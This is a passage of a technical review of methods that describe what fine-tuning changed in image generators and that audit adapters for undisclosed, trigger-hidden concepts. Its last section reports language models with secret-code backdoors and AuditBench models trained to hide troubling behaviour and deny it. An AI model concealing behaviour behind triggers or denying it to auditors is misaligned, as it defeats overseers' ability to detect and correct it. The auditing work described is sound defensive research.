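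The Anole-7B test also includes a narrower change, in which the researchers fine-tuned only the detokenizer, the part that turns the predicted pieces into pixels. This can alter colours and textures, but the rest of the model still determines what the picture contains.

### Does more training mean more change?

The ten-level test depends on training steps being a good measure of how much a model has changed. Wang and Gao define this change as the distance between the output distributions of the base and fine-tuned models. They argue that a fine-tuned model starts close to its base and moves further away as training exposes it to more of the new style. The distance has to keep growing, though not necessarily at a steady rate, until the model starts to overfit, that is, to copy its training images instead of learning what they have in common.

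This is plausible for styles but not always true. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with LoRA adapters, the models trained on photographs were slightly closer to their base after 1,000 steps than after 250.

With very few training images, the effect of further training can be even less regular. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-Shot Fine-tuning*, measured how closely a model's images resembled its training images. The resemblance rose, fell as noisy patterns appeared, then rose again until the model could produce only copies of the training images. During the noisy stage, further training would make a model show less of the intended subject or style. With more training images, the fall came later and was milder.

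Overfitting can also begin before a model has learned its subject. *T-LoRA* (2025) shows pictures from an adapter trained on a single photograph of a cat. After 200 steps, the adapter was already copying a flower from its training data but still couldn't draw the cat correctly.

Wang and Gao used more images than this, about 27 per style in their synthetic dataset and 50 in the style-transfer dataset, so 200 steps probably caused fewer problems. They could have checked by measuring each version's distance from the base model with an image encoder that FineXL does not use. If two versions were in the wrong order, a method that ranked them correctly by their images would be counted as wrong.

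The gaps between levels also differ in their effect. If the levels are 20 training steps apart, going from 20 to 40 steps doubles the training, while going from 180 to 200 adds only 11%. The last few versions may look almost identical, but swapping two of them counts as much as swapping the first two.

### Getting the amount right with the wrong words

A method can rank all ten models perfectly and still describe the change incorrectly. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model's pictures more cartoonish, but a method outputs "vivid", with a score that rises from 0.1 to 1.0 as training continues. Its error would be 0, but a reader would expect bright photographs instead of cartoons.

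Wang and Gao come closest to checking the words with their multiple-choice test of the VLMs' concept lists, which did not include the other five methods. The test used the VLMs' proposed concepts before FineXL weighted them, so it can't show whether the highest-scoring concepts were the right ones.

CompCon's benchmark grades whether a method names the right difference, but Dunlap and colleagues created those differences by changing prompts rather than by fine-tuning. To check their automatic grader, GPT-4o, they had three people mark 25 answers using the same rules. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, GPT-4o's agreement with the three people was 0.635, almost as high as their agreement with one another, 0.667. A similar grader could mark descriptions of fine-tuned models. Wang and Gao don't report checking GPT-4o's scores for the text-only methods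 against human scores.

None of these tests gives a method credit for correctly reporting a change that the researchers did not plan. Wang and Gao treat each style as one aspect, but a model fine-tuned on one painter's work may learn to produce more portraits as well as a certain kind of brushwork. The synthetic images come from Stable Diffusion 3.5, so a version 2.1 model trained on them could also pick up the newer model's general look.

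Fine-tuning can cause large unplanned changes. Laria and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ten different subjects using DreamBooth, then used images from the resulting models to classify photographs of flowers. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.88 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 12.21 points, so some drops were far larger than the average.

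## Which kinds of change are described and which are missed

Most of the tests so far involve art styles, but fine-tuning can also change how many people are in a picture, what they look like, or how varied the pictures are. A change appears in a description only if the proposer detects it in a small sample, a short phrase can express it, and the ranker scores that phrase as a better fit for one model's images than for the other's. The proposer rarely detects some kinds of change, while others fail only at the ranking step.

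### What vision-language models detect in image pairs

Three benchmarks from 2026 test the first step. Kim, Lee and Park (2026), in *VLM-SubtleBench*, wrote 13,000 questions about pairs of very similar images, such as which of the two contains more people. They tested 12 VLMs and had people answer a tenth of the questions. The best VLM averaged 77.8% and people averaged 95.5%, but the gap depends heavily on the type of difference:

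| Type of difference | Guessing | Best VLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expression | 50% | 93.1% | 93% |
| Image quality | 50% | 87.6% | 99% |
| Object added or missing | 23% | 87.5% | 97% |
| Action or pose | 50% | 84.9% | 98% |
| Colour, size or shape of an object | 36% | 83.6% | 92% |
| State of an object, e.g. peeled | 50% | 80.7% | 93% |
| Number of objects | 49% | 79.9% | 97% |
| Camera viewpoint | 42% | 68.5% | 98% |
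| Position | 37% | 59.9% | 95% |

*The benchmark's tenth type, which of two video frames came first, has no counterpart in a comparison of generators.*

These questions specify what the VLM should look for. When the VLMs had to describe the difference in their own words, the best one scored only 43.0%, as judged by a language model. A proposer has to do this harder task, because nobody knows in advance which property the fine-tuning changed.

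The VLMs in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Wan and colleagues tested several newer ones on VDiff-Bench, where the VLM has to pick the real change from a list that also includes two false changes and a "no difference" option.

| Kind of change | Lowest of 11 VLMs | Median | Highest | Without the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of one object or area | 73.5% | 92.4% | 95.9% | 34.1% |
| Colour of the whole image | 1.4% | 83.7% | 93.9% | 27.2% |
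| Brightness | 18.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 31.3% |
| Noise or resolution | 3.3% | 97.3% | 100% | 32.7% |
| Texture | 3.4% | 76.8% | 87.6% | 32.8% |
| Object replaced or resized | 46.2% | 89.9% | 97.5% | 35.7% |
| Object added or missing | 32.8% | 64.2% | 79.6% | 61.2% |
| Position | 43.7% | 80.4% | 88.6% | 57.6% |

The last column shows how well a program did using only the capital letters and punctuation in the answer options. It reached about 60% on position and on added or missing objects, so the VLMs' scores for those two may overstate their ability.

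The choice of VLM can determine whether a whole kind of change goes unreported. Grok 4.3 scored 96.4% on changes of motion but 5.3% on noise and 15.3% on texture. When Grok 4.3 and the three smallest VLMs failed on changes of colour, brightness, noise and texture, they usually answered that nothing had changed.

*MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, with 2,000 pairs of images in which an image editor changed one thing. An answer counts as right only if the VLM correctly describes the change, names the object and draws a box around it in each image. Out of 100, Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 68 when an object had changed, 59 for an attribute such as colour, 48 for position and 22 for number. These scores understate how well VLMs describe changes, because a correct description with a misplaced box counts as wrong. But the order of difficulty was the same for a small model that the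 researchers trained for the task, which scored 92, 91, 82 and 67.

### Colour and style

The evidence that explanations can describe a change is strongest for colour and style. VisDiff and FineXL both performed well on art styles, and both found stronger colours in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The proposer is also unlikely to be the main source of error. In VDiff-Bench, the median VLM identified 83.7% of whole-image colour changes from a single pair of images, even though the changes shifted each colour channel by at most 12 on a scale of 0 to 255.

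Slight changes to one object are harder to detect. In Kim and colleagues' tests with simple shapes, GPT-4o needed a brightness change of about 25% to exceed 70% accuracy, and with a change of 5% it did about as well as guessing.

Training for another purpose can also change colour. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to follow prompts such as "Four wolves in the park" more accurately. One method trained the model on a fixed set of the base model's own images, giving more weight to those that matched the prompt well. The resulting model often produced over-saturated pictures. A report of "intense colours" would be correct for such a model, although its publisher might describe it only as better at counting.

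### Objects and scenes

VisDiff can find unexpected changes in subject matter. Dunlap and colleagues compared ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce it. For the class "horizontal bar", VisDiff reported more "men's gymnastics events" in the newer set. The researchers checked the images and found photographs from the 2012 Olympics, which took place after ImageNet was collected. This timing is strong evidence that the difference was real.

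That finding came from comparing the collections one class at a time. When the researchers compared all the classes together, the top phrase was "photos taken from Instagram". Narrowing the comparison should help with generators too. If fine-tuning has put more children into park scenes, a comparison restricted to park prompts is much more likely to show it than one that also covers kitchens and mountains.

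Captions often omit small details. VisDiff failed to separate cupcakes with buttercream from cupcakes with fondant because its captions were too generic. If the captioner writes "decorated cupcakes" for both sets, GPT-4 has no difference to report, and the ranker never receives the right phrase. Dunlap and colleagues suggest prompting the captioner for details that matter in the relevant field, but this requires some idea of where the change might be. Giving the images directly to a VLM removes the captioning step, but the VLM may still miss details such as the type of icing.

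Crowded scenes make the proposer's task harder. In Kim and colleagues' tests with simple shapes, GPT-4o almost always identified a missing object when the scene had four or fewer objects, but its accuracy fell below 60% when there were more than 32.

GPT-5's accuracy on added or missing objects rose from 75.4% to 86.5% when the researchers drew boxes around the largest pixel differences, but its accuracy on image quality fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. Drawing boxes, like the pixel clustering in Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick's captioner, works only if the two images have nearly the same layout.

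### A subject's features

Wang and Gao tested FineXL on facial features as well as styles. They used a technique that edits a diffusion model's internal representation of an image to add a moustache, at five increasing strengths. They also changed the VLM's instructions so that it listed features of the subject instead of the style. FineXL's weight for "mustache" rose at every step:

0.04, 0.34, 0.83, 0.87, 0.90

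The weights rank the five strengths correctly, but the last three are so close that random variation could easily change their order. Wang and Gao point out that the relationship between strength and weight need not be linear, because the edit and the weight belong to different embedding spaces.

The reported average ranking error for facial features is 0.3 places for FineXL, 0.8 for GSCLIP and 0.9 for VisDiff. The moustache weights shown for FineXL have an error of 0, so its average must also include other features or runs. If every ranking had five levels, a random order would give an average error of 1.6, and giving every level the same score would give 1.2. GSCLIP and VisDiff would then have done better than chance, but FineXL would still be clearly ahead.

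This test is easier than describing a fine-tuned model. The edit is meant to change one feature, while fine-tuning on photographs of a man with a moustache could also change the face, clothes and background. The researchers also knew to ask about the subject. Someone who doesn't know what changed should run the VLM with both sets of instructions and combine the two lists of concepts.

Small features in an image, such as hands, may need a different approach. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* crops individual objects from street photographs and compares only objects of the same class, such as pedestrians with pedestrians. Each crop includes a margin for context, and a red box marks the object. The researchers argue that comparing whole images would tend to miss relevant differences because street scenes contain so many objects. They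 did not run that comparison, so it is unknown how much cropping helps.

The crops did not solve the problem completely. On sets built from exact labels, the best version scored 60% for its top phrase and 83% for its top five. Some of the differences were hard even for people to identify, such as the difference between a parked car and a stopped car with a driver inside.

An analyst could use the same technique on generated images by cropping every hand or face. But an object detector may not recognise a badly distorted hand, which would leave the worst cases out of the comparison. Counting the hands detected in each model's images would help reveal this.

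### Position, number and size

Changes of position can be missed at two steps. The best VLM in Kim and colleagues' study scored 35 percentage points below people on position, and even a correct phrase from the VLM would then go to CLIP, which judges position poorly. FineXL also uses CLIP, so it probably has the same weakness.

VisDiffBench has no differences of position, size or image quality, so it is unknown how often VisDiff would miss such changes. Dunlap and colleagues explain that image searches don't reliably supply examples of these differences. A search for "a cat to the left of a dog" often returns pictures with the cat on the right.

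In Kim and colleagues' tests with simple shapes, GPT-4o reliably recognised changes in size only when a large object grew or shrank substantially.

Changes in number are also hard to describe because the right number depends on the prompt. Fan and colleagues' fine-tuned models added wolves to pictures that had shown fewer than four. A model that counts better than its base model will add animals for some prompts and remove them for others, so neither "more animals" nor "fewer animals" describes the change. The accurate description is "the number of animals matches the prompt more often", and CLIP can't check this from the image alone.

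An object detector is better suited to these changes. For each image, it gives the number of objects and the position and size of each. If n is the number the prompt asks for and m the number the detector finds, the average of |m − n| shows how well each model counts:

| Prompt asks for | Base model draws | Fine-tuned model draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wolves | 2 | 4 |
| 2 cats | 4 | 2 |
| 3 cups | 3 | 3 |
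| **Average number** | **3** | **3** |
| **Average error** | **1.33** | **0** |

The average number of objects is the same for both models, so a phrase about "many objects" would find no difference.

### Image quality and blur

Noise is easy for a good VLM to detect, and five of the 11 VLMs in VDiff-Bench identified it in every pair. Texture was harder, with a best score of 87.6%. Most of the texture pairs consist of a photograph of a face and a copy with smoothed skin, a change that a model fine-tuned on retouched portraits could easily show.

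The ranker may still reject a correct phrase, because CLIP processes small copies of the images. The version in VisDiff takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 × 1,024 pixels combines about

(1,024 / 224)² ≈ 21

pixels into one. If the program averages them and the noise in each pixel is independent, the noise falls by a factor of √21, or about 4.6. The noise in VDiff-Bench has a standard deviation of 15 on a scale of 0 to 255, and this would fall to about 3. A VLM that receives the full-size images could therefore report noise that is barely visible to CLIP.

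Blur that spreads over many pixels remains visible in a shrunken image better than fine noise does. It is still safer to measure noise and sharpness on the full-size images, as Dunlap and colleagues did with saturation.

VisDiff's instructions to GPT-4 include "low quality" as an example of an acceptable phrase, so the method can propose changes in image quality. But GPT-4 receives only captions, and a caption such as "a man on a bicycle" doesn't show whether the image was sharp.

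### Who is depicted

Fine-tuning can unintentionally change the sex, age or apparent ethnicity of the people in a model's images, as happened with the prompt "CEO" after He and colleagues trained a model on Naruto pictures. These differences are easy to describe but also easy to miss, because changes for different prompts can cancel out, for example if "CEO" now produces more men and "nurse" more women.

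Comparing the models one prompt at a time solves this but requires many images per prompt. Suppose 80% of the base model's images for "CEO" show men, and 60% of the fine-tuned model's do. With 100 images from each model, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.06

so a difference of 0.20 is clear. With 20 images from each, the standard error is 0.14 and the result could easily be chance.

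Errors in classifying the people make the difference look smaller. If the classifier is wrong in a fraction e of cases for both men and women, the measured difference is

(1 − 2e) × the true difference

With an error rate of 20%, the 20-point difference would appear as 12 points. At 50%, it would disappear.

Such errors are a problem for tools that look for biases without a fixed list. One of these, OpenBias, proposes possible biases for a caption and then asks a visual question-answering model about the generated images. *MineTheGap* (2025) reports that OpenBias found no bias for some captions that *MineTheGap*'s own method scored as highly biased. In one case, the question-answering model could not reliably tell a child's age or race. *MineTheGap* instead generates many detailed variations of the prompt, such as ones that specify particular face-paint patterns, to expose the generator's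 biases.

The choice of prompts can also hide a change. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) introduces a method that searches for prompts that produce biased results, so nobody has to write a list of suspicious ones. The researchers also recommend it for checking models that someone has tried to debias.

Both methods look for bias in a single model. To find out what fine-tuning changed, an analyst can run the search on each model, pool the prompts it finds, and count who appears in each model's images for those prompts. Searching only the base model could miss a bias that fine-tuning introduced.

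### Variety of output

A fine-tuned model may produce much the same picture every time it receives a given prompt. VisDiff has difficulty reporting this lack of variety because its ranker scores one image at a time. That works for descriptions such as "dark" or "cartoonish", but variety can only be judged across a group of images.

Sometimes the loss of variety shows up indirectly. If every dog has become a golden retriever, "golden retriever" will score well. But the repeated feature may differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the base model is equally likely to set any scene by day or by night, while the fine-tuned model always makes the same choice for a given prompt. Two seeds per prompt might give these results:

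| Prompt | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A beach | Day, night | Day, day |
| A street | Night, day | Night, night |
| A forest | Day, night | Day, day |
| A harbour | Day, night | Night, night |

Each model has produced four day scenes and four night scenes. If CLIP gives all night scenes one score and all day scenes another, "a night scene" has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 and does not distinguish the models. FineXL would also miss the change, because it averages the shifts, and those towards day cancel those towards night.

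With only one seed per prompt, both models would produce a mixture of day and night scenes, and the images would not show the difference between the models. The usual advice to use many prompts with one seed each is therefore wrong for measuring variety.

Another obstacle is that VisDiff instructs GPT-4 to shorten "Different types of vehicles including cars, trucks, boats, and RVs" to "vehicles". This gives CLIP a phrase it can score but removes the information about variety.

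A simple way to measure variety is to generate several images per prompt and calculate how different they are:

D = average of [1 − cos(e_a, e_b)]

Here e_a and e_b are the embeddings of two images from the same model and prompt, and the average is over all such pairs. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.6 between a day image and a night image of the same scene, and 0.9 between two images with the same lighting. In the example, D is 0.4 for the base model and 0.1 for the fine-tuned model.

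D doesn't show what has become less varied. To find out, an analyst can give a VLM several images from each model for one prompt and ask which properties vary in one group but not in the other. If it answers "time of day", a program can label every image as day or night and count the prompts for which all the images match. With five seeds per prompt, a model that produces day and night images with equal probability would give five matching images for about 6% of prompts (2 × 0.5⁵). The fine-tuned model in the example would give matching images for every prompt.

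Neither VisDiffBench nor Wang and Gao's tests include a loss of variety, so it is unclear how often existing methods would detect one indirectly.

### The meaning of a particular word

Fine-tuning can also change what a particular word or phrase produces. Fan and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to produce whiskey-related pictures for the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. They fine-tuned the model on this prompt, using a program trained on human judgements to score each image. Afterwards, the model produced pictures of flowers, and the average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

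This change is easy to describe once someone has generated images from the right prompt, because any current VLM can tell a whiskey bottle from a rose. But a list of ordinary captions is unlikely to contain "Four roses", and one such prompt would barely affect FineXL's average. Describing the change as "flowers" without giving the prompt would also be misleading, since the model doesn't add flowers to pictures in general.

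The description therefore has to be conditional on the prompt, as in "for the prompt 'Four roses', flowers instead of whiskey". CompCon can produce descriptions of this form because it searches for the kind of prompt that brings out each difference, but it needs at least one such prompt to start from.

Testing a list of ambiguous words would catch some of these changes. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine. An analyst can generate 20 images per word with each model and count how often each meaning appears. Brand names and the names of well-known people also belong on the list. So do ordinary words for whatever the model was trained on, since training on one dog could change what "dog" produces. This approach tests only the words someone thinks to include, so it is unlikely to find a trigger that the model's creator deliberately hid.

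## Auditing a model for undisclosed changes

The publisher of a fine-tuned model may leave a change out of its description, by accident or on purpose. If the change appears only with a trigger, an ordinary list of test prompts can miss it. An auditor who has the model's files can also examine the weights, which contain traces of the training even when nobody knows the trigger.

### What adapter files disclose

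Many adapter files record how their creators made them. In a July 2026 survey of 63,288 image adapters from one large hosting platform, Africa and colleagues found that the amount of detail depends mostly on the training software. About 21% of the adapters came from a program that records the training settings, information about the images, and how often captions and trigger words occurred. Another 45% came from a program that records only the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word. The rest varied in how much they recorded.

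A detailed record can expose a crude attempt at concealment. Among the 13,224 adapters with such records, 12.4% used a rare word or a code as their trigger. This is usually harmless, because a rare word lets users generate a subject without changing what ordinary words produce. Only 22 adapters (0.2%) showed the full pattern that the researchers associate with hiding a change behind a trigger.

The true number could be higher, since uploaders can edit or delete these records, and those hiding something have the most reason to. A recorded trigger is worth trying as a prompt, but an adapter with no recorded trigger may still have one.

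### Searching for an undisclosed concept

In October 2026, Qiu and colleagues described SCOPE, a method for finding the main concept that a creator trained an adapter to produce. The auditor has the adapter and a compatible base model, but no trigger, training images or list of suspected concepts. SCOPE returns a prompt that brings out the hidden concept and images generated from that prompt.

Generating images for every possible prompt would take far too long. SCOPE therefore uses the weights to predict which prompts the adapter will affect most, and generates images only for those.

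The prediction comes from the correction B·A that the adapter adds to a layer. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into separate directions. If v_j is one of the input directions and σ_j its strength, the size of the correction for an input z is given by

‖B·A·z‖² = Σ_j σ_j² (v_j · z)²

The adapter has no effect on an input at right angles to every v_j, and a large effect on one that lines up with the strongest directions. Some layers take their input directly from the prompt's text, so a program can calculate this match without generating an image. The full procedure has seven steps:

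1. SCOPE finds the two strongest input directions in each suitable layer of the text encoder and the denoising network.
2. It assembles a vocabulary of ordinary words, common two-word phrases and new words built from two or three word fragments. The new words matter because a text encoder may split a name such as "chunli" into several pieces.
3. It scores each word or phrase by how well its vectors match the two directions, and keeps 50 for each of three parts of the model.
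4. It combines these into prompts with three words or phrases from each part, then improves the prompts with an evolutionary search. In each of 100 rounds, the program favours the best of 48 prompts, exchanges pieces between them and makes random substitutions. It runs the whole search three times.
5. Both models generate five images for each prompt on the resulting shortlist, using the same seeds.
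6. SCOPE discards a prompt if the adapted model's five images resemble one another less than the base model's five do. Training on one subject should make the images more consistent.
7. It ranks the remaining prompts and returns the best one.

The final ranking uses this score:

consensus + 0.5 × distinctiveness

Consensus is the average similarity between a prompt's images and the adapted model's images for the other remaining prompts. Distinctiveness is the average dissimilarity from the base model's images. Suppose one prompt produces a particular woman's face, as do most prompts on the shortlist, and another produces a pattern that appears for no other prompt. The face has a consensus of 0.8 and a distinctiveness of 0.4, while the pattern has a consensus of 0.4 and a distinctiveness of 0.7. The face scores 1.0 and the pattern 0.75, so the face ranks higher even though the pattern is less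 like the base model's images.

### Results on adapters with known concepts

The researchers tested SCOPE on 164 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The 48 they collected from public sites add anime characters and art styles. They trained the other 116 themselves, on photographs of 19 real people and generated pictures of 10 invented ones. For each person, they trained two adapters per base model, one triggered by a readable name and the other by a meaningless code.

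The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and measuring their average cosine distance in CLIP's space from the average of ten reference images of the true concept. They counted a distance of up to 0.3 as a match. Even the real trigger would not score zero, because pictures of the same person differ from one another.

The researchers compared SCOPE with six earlier methods. Four of them, VisDiff, CompCon, DriftScope and DPO-Diff-EPO, look for differences between two models. DPO-Diff-EPO is a prompt optimiser that the researchers adapted to make the two models' images differ as much as possible. PEZ has an easier task, because it receives example images of the concept and finds a prompt that reproduces them.

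| Method | Average | Anime characters | Invented people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.178 | 0.078 |
| PEZ (with example images) | 0.183 | 0.190 | 0.196 | 0.171 |
| VisDiff | 0.383 | 0.393 | 0.333 | 0.396 |
| DriftScope | 0.435 | 0.416 | 0.437 | 0.451 |
| CompCon | 0.475 | 0.404 | 0.462 | 0.543 |
| DPO-Diff-EPO | 0.509 | 0.490 | 0.449 | 0.552 |

*Distance from the true concept, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters with readable triggers. Lower is better.*

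The sixth method, PAIA, checks whether a model has learned a concept that the auditor supplies as example images, and it returns no prompt. The researchers tested this ability by asking about one true and one false concept for each adapter. The reported rates are consistent with 51 adapters and 102 questions, of which SCOPE got 2 wrong, PAIA 5 and PEZ 6. All of PAIA's errors were false alarms, so it is a good tool for an auditor who already suspects a specific concept.

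Most of SCOPE's accuracy comes from the weights. Replacing the strongest input directions with random ones raised the average distance from 0.114 to 0.334, while using the weights alone, without the image comparison, raised it only to 0.130. Keeping the image comparison but leaving out consensus was worse, at 0.208, because the ranking then favoured whatever differed most visibly from the base model, which is often not what the creator was training for.

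These distances may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the same CLIP model helped choose the prompts and measured the results, and no people judged the images. The prompts are also hard to read. The best prompt for an adapter of the video-game character Chun-Li included "chunligirl" and "chunchunli". The images are the useful evidence, but someone still has to describe what they show.

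### Why describing image sets did poorly

VisDiff did best among the methods that received no information about the concept, but its average of 0.383 is well above the 0.3 limit. A version of SCOPE that took random prompts from the vocabulary and chose among them by their images did almost as well, with a score of 0.393.

The choice of prompts is probably the main reason. Qiu and colleagues ran VisDiff on images that both models had generated from the same generic prompts. If an adapter draws a certain person only when the prompt contains that person's name, these images may show no trace of the person, and no captioner or ranker could then detect the change. VisDiff describes the images it receives and doesn't search for more revealing prompts.

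Descriptions were also at a disadvantage in the scoring because the researchers used VisDiff's phrases as prompts. A phrase such as "a woman with short dark hair" can accurately describe an adapter's images and still score badly, because it produces many different women when used as a prompt.

This comparison did not include art styles, which VisDiff describes well. SCOPE did worse on art styles than on people, with distances for styles of 0.264 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 on SDXL.

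The comparison is therefore good evidence that descriptions based on generic prompts don't identify an undisclosed person or character. It doesn't show whether VisDiff's phrases were false. The two methods could work well together. SCOPE would find a revealing prompt, both models would generate images from that prompt and variations on it, and VisDiff or a VLM would describe the difference. Qiu and colleagues did not test this combination.

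### Finding side effects with DriftScope

Laria and colleagues developed DriftScope, which ranks words by how much fine-tuning has changed the model's handling of them, including words that the creator never meant to affect.

It does this by comparing cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each region of the developing picture draws on each word of the prompt. For a prompt p, the difference between the two models is

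D(p) = average over seeds of Σ |A_base − A_tuned|

where A stands for the values in the maps, and the sum covers all the chosen layers, regions and words.

The search starts from a template such as "A photo of a ___". A language model fills the blank, and both image models run the first four steps of generation, which determine the picture's broad content. The program then adjusts the language model's input so that D is larger for the next word it produces. Laria and colleagues ran this search 100 times for each of five templates and kept the five words that came up most often.

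After Stable Diffusion 3.5 was trained on pictures of a dog, the words for it included "bible", "dragon" and "devil", while those for version 2.1 included "dog", "woman" and "car". The words for the model from which SPM had removed nudity included "body", "goddess" and "woman". A publisher who tested only the new dog, or only the removal of nudity, would probably not try most of these words.

To check whether the pictures had changed, the researchers generated 100 images per word with each model and measured the CLIP similarity of matching pairs. For the SPM model, the average was 0.88 for the words DriftScope ranked as most changed and 0.96 for those it ranked as most stable, so the ranking was informative. For the dog model based on Stable Diffusion 3.5, both averages were 0.81, so by this measure the pictures for the words ranked as most changed had not changed more than those for the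 words ranked as most stable.

Its words are therefore best treated as probe prompts to test. D also covers the whole prompt, so a high value may come partly from the template. The search takes a lot of computation and breaks down if fine-tuning has badly damaged the model.

DriftScope's weak result in Qiu and colleagues' comparison is unsurprising, since methods were scored only on identifying the main trained concept. SCOPE would be of little help to an auditor who wants to know what else changed, because it returns one main concept and leaves out side effects.

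### Meaningless triggers and deliberate concealment

Readable triggers make the search easier because SCOPE can often rebuild part of a name from word fragments. When the trigger was a meaningless code, the average distance across both base models rose from 0.129 to 0.252. That average is still within the 0.3 limit, but the distance for invented people on SDXL was 0.358. SCOPE can succeed without finding the code itself, because another prompt can activate some of the same directions in the weights and produce the same person.

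Qiu and colleagues also tested adapters trained to resist this kind of search. The adapter could still produce its concept in 86.2% of cases, and SCOPE missed the concept in 4.0% of those. These percentages are consistent with 25 of 29 adapters still producing their concept and SCOPE missing one of the 25. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 20%. The test also covered only one way of resisting the search.

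The tests also covered only adapters for two older model families, loaded one at a time, and the searches covered only English words and phrases. If an adapter contains two equally strong concepts, SCOPE may find only one. The paper points out that a failed search is not evidence that an adapter is harmless.

### Screening without generating images

An auditor who suspects that an adapter produces child sexual abuse material cannot check by generating images. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation without Generation* that trying to generate such material is unlawful in the United States and several other jurisdictions, whatever the purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds. This rules out VisDiff, FineXL and every other method that compares images, as well as the second half of SCOPE.

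Africa and colleagues developed a classifier that uses only the weights, so it needs no prompts and never runs the image generator. Each strong direction in an adapter has an input side, which SCOPE uses, and an output side, which is the change the adapter adds when the input matches. The classifier takes the strongest output direction from each of a set of layers, joins them into one vector, and applies a simple statistical model to it.

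The researchers used no abuse material. They trained 300 harmless adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and tested whether a classifier could identify the age group from the weights. The average AUROC was 0.993. They then applied the classifier to 627 harmless adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, and it assigned none of them to an age group with more than 70% confidence. By the rule of three, the true rate of such errors is probably below about 0.5% for adapters of this kind.

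When the adapters showed an age group only in response to a trigger, the average AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.83 (guessing gives 0.5). With triggers, the AUROC was 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths.

These figures don't measure how well the classifier would detect real abuse-material adapters. It recognises the age of the people in the training images, so it would presumably also flag an adapter trained on ordinary pictures of children. Africa and colleagues describe the method as one moderation check to use alongside others.

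Suriyakumar and colleagues did test real cases, using 126 adapters that authorised organisations held. Their method feeds random noise to the adapted model and records the activity in its internal layers, without turning it into a picture. It therefore runs the model but produces no image. The classifier caught every abuse-material adapter, with these error rates:

| Base model | Abuse-material adapters caught | Highest miss rate compatible with this result | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged |
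|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | 15% | under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 of 34 | 8% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 of 74 | 4% | 4.21% |

*The third column is a 95% limit calculated from the number of adapters.*

The classifier also flagged about 2% to 4% of adapters for adult sexual content. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that some of these flags may be correct, because the adapters' creators could have used abuse material without disclosing it.

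A classifier with a low error rate can still produce many false alarms on a large platform. Suppose users upload 100,000 adapters, 20 of which can produce abuse material. A classifier that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 1,020 adapters, and only about 2% of those flags would be correct. Trained staff can use the flags to decide which adapters to examine first, but a flag can't justify an accusation.

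The two approaches detect partly different things. When Africa and colleagues compared them on harmless adapters, the weights did better at distinguishing age groups (0.993 against 0.967), and the internal activity did better across seven kinds of subject (0.986 against 0.976). Combining them raised the score across the seven kinds of subject to at least 0.993.

### Turning weights into words

A classifier can detect only the kinds of change it was trained to detect. For language models, Diff Interpretation Tuning can instead describe a change from the weights. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025; accepted to ICLR 2026) introduced the method.

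The method starts with thousands of fine-tuned versions of one language model, each with a known change. The researchers train a single adapter that works with all of them. When they load it on top of any version and ask "What topic were you trained on?", the model should answer correctly. They can then load the same adapter on a version whose topic they don't know.

In the main test, each version kept returning to a hidden topic, such as basketball, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the extra adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on 100 others. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These were the results for Qwen3-4B, a small language model:

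| Way of finding the topic | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.21 |
| Asking 20 varied questions | 1.38 |
| Asking 20 varied questions with the secret code | 4.73 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning, without the code | 4.76 |

Without the code, the method did as well as a questioner who knew it. Training each version cost less than two cents.

The adapter's main weakness is that it worked only for the kind of change it was trained on. The adapter for hidden topics scored 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories, while one trained for news scored 4.22. The hidden-topic adapter also did much worse on versions of Qwen3-4B in which fine-tuning had changed every weight, scoring 2.75.

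The method also could not recover triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained it to report the secret code instead of the topic, it found none of the 100 codes for any of the five models they tried. They suggest that working backwards from a behavior to its trigger may be inherently harder than identifying the behavior.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) extended the method to a much larger model and a wider range of changes. The researchers tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 language models that each hide a troubling behaviour and have been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator with the new adapter and ten guesses per model identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the best alternative tool. The adapter also often reported behaviours that a model did not have, especially when applied to the unmodified model, so an auditor would have to test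 every answer.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for image generators. An image generator produces only pictures, so it can't answer questions about itself as a language model can, and a separate system would have to translate its weights into words.

*AutoLoRA* (2025) offers a partial solution. It trains an encoder to turn an image adapter's weights into a vector in CLIP's text space. A VLM captions images made with each adapter, and the encoder learns to produce a vector close to the caption's. A user can then type a request and get the adapters with the closest vectors. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) similarly maps the weights of fine-tuned image models to the names of their training categories. *Adapters as Data* (2026) also places image adapters in a common space, but uses that space to edit the adapters.

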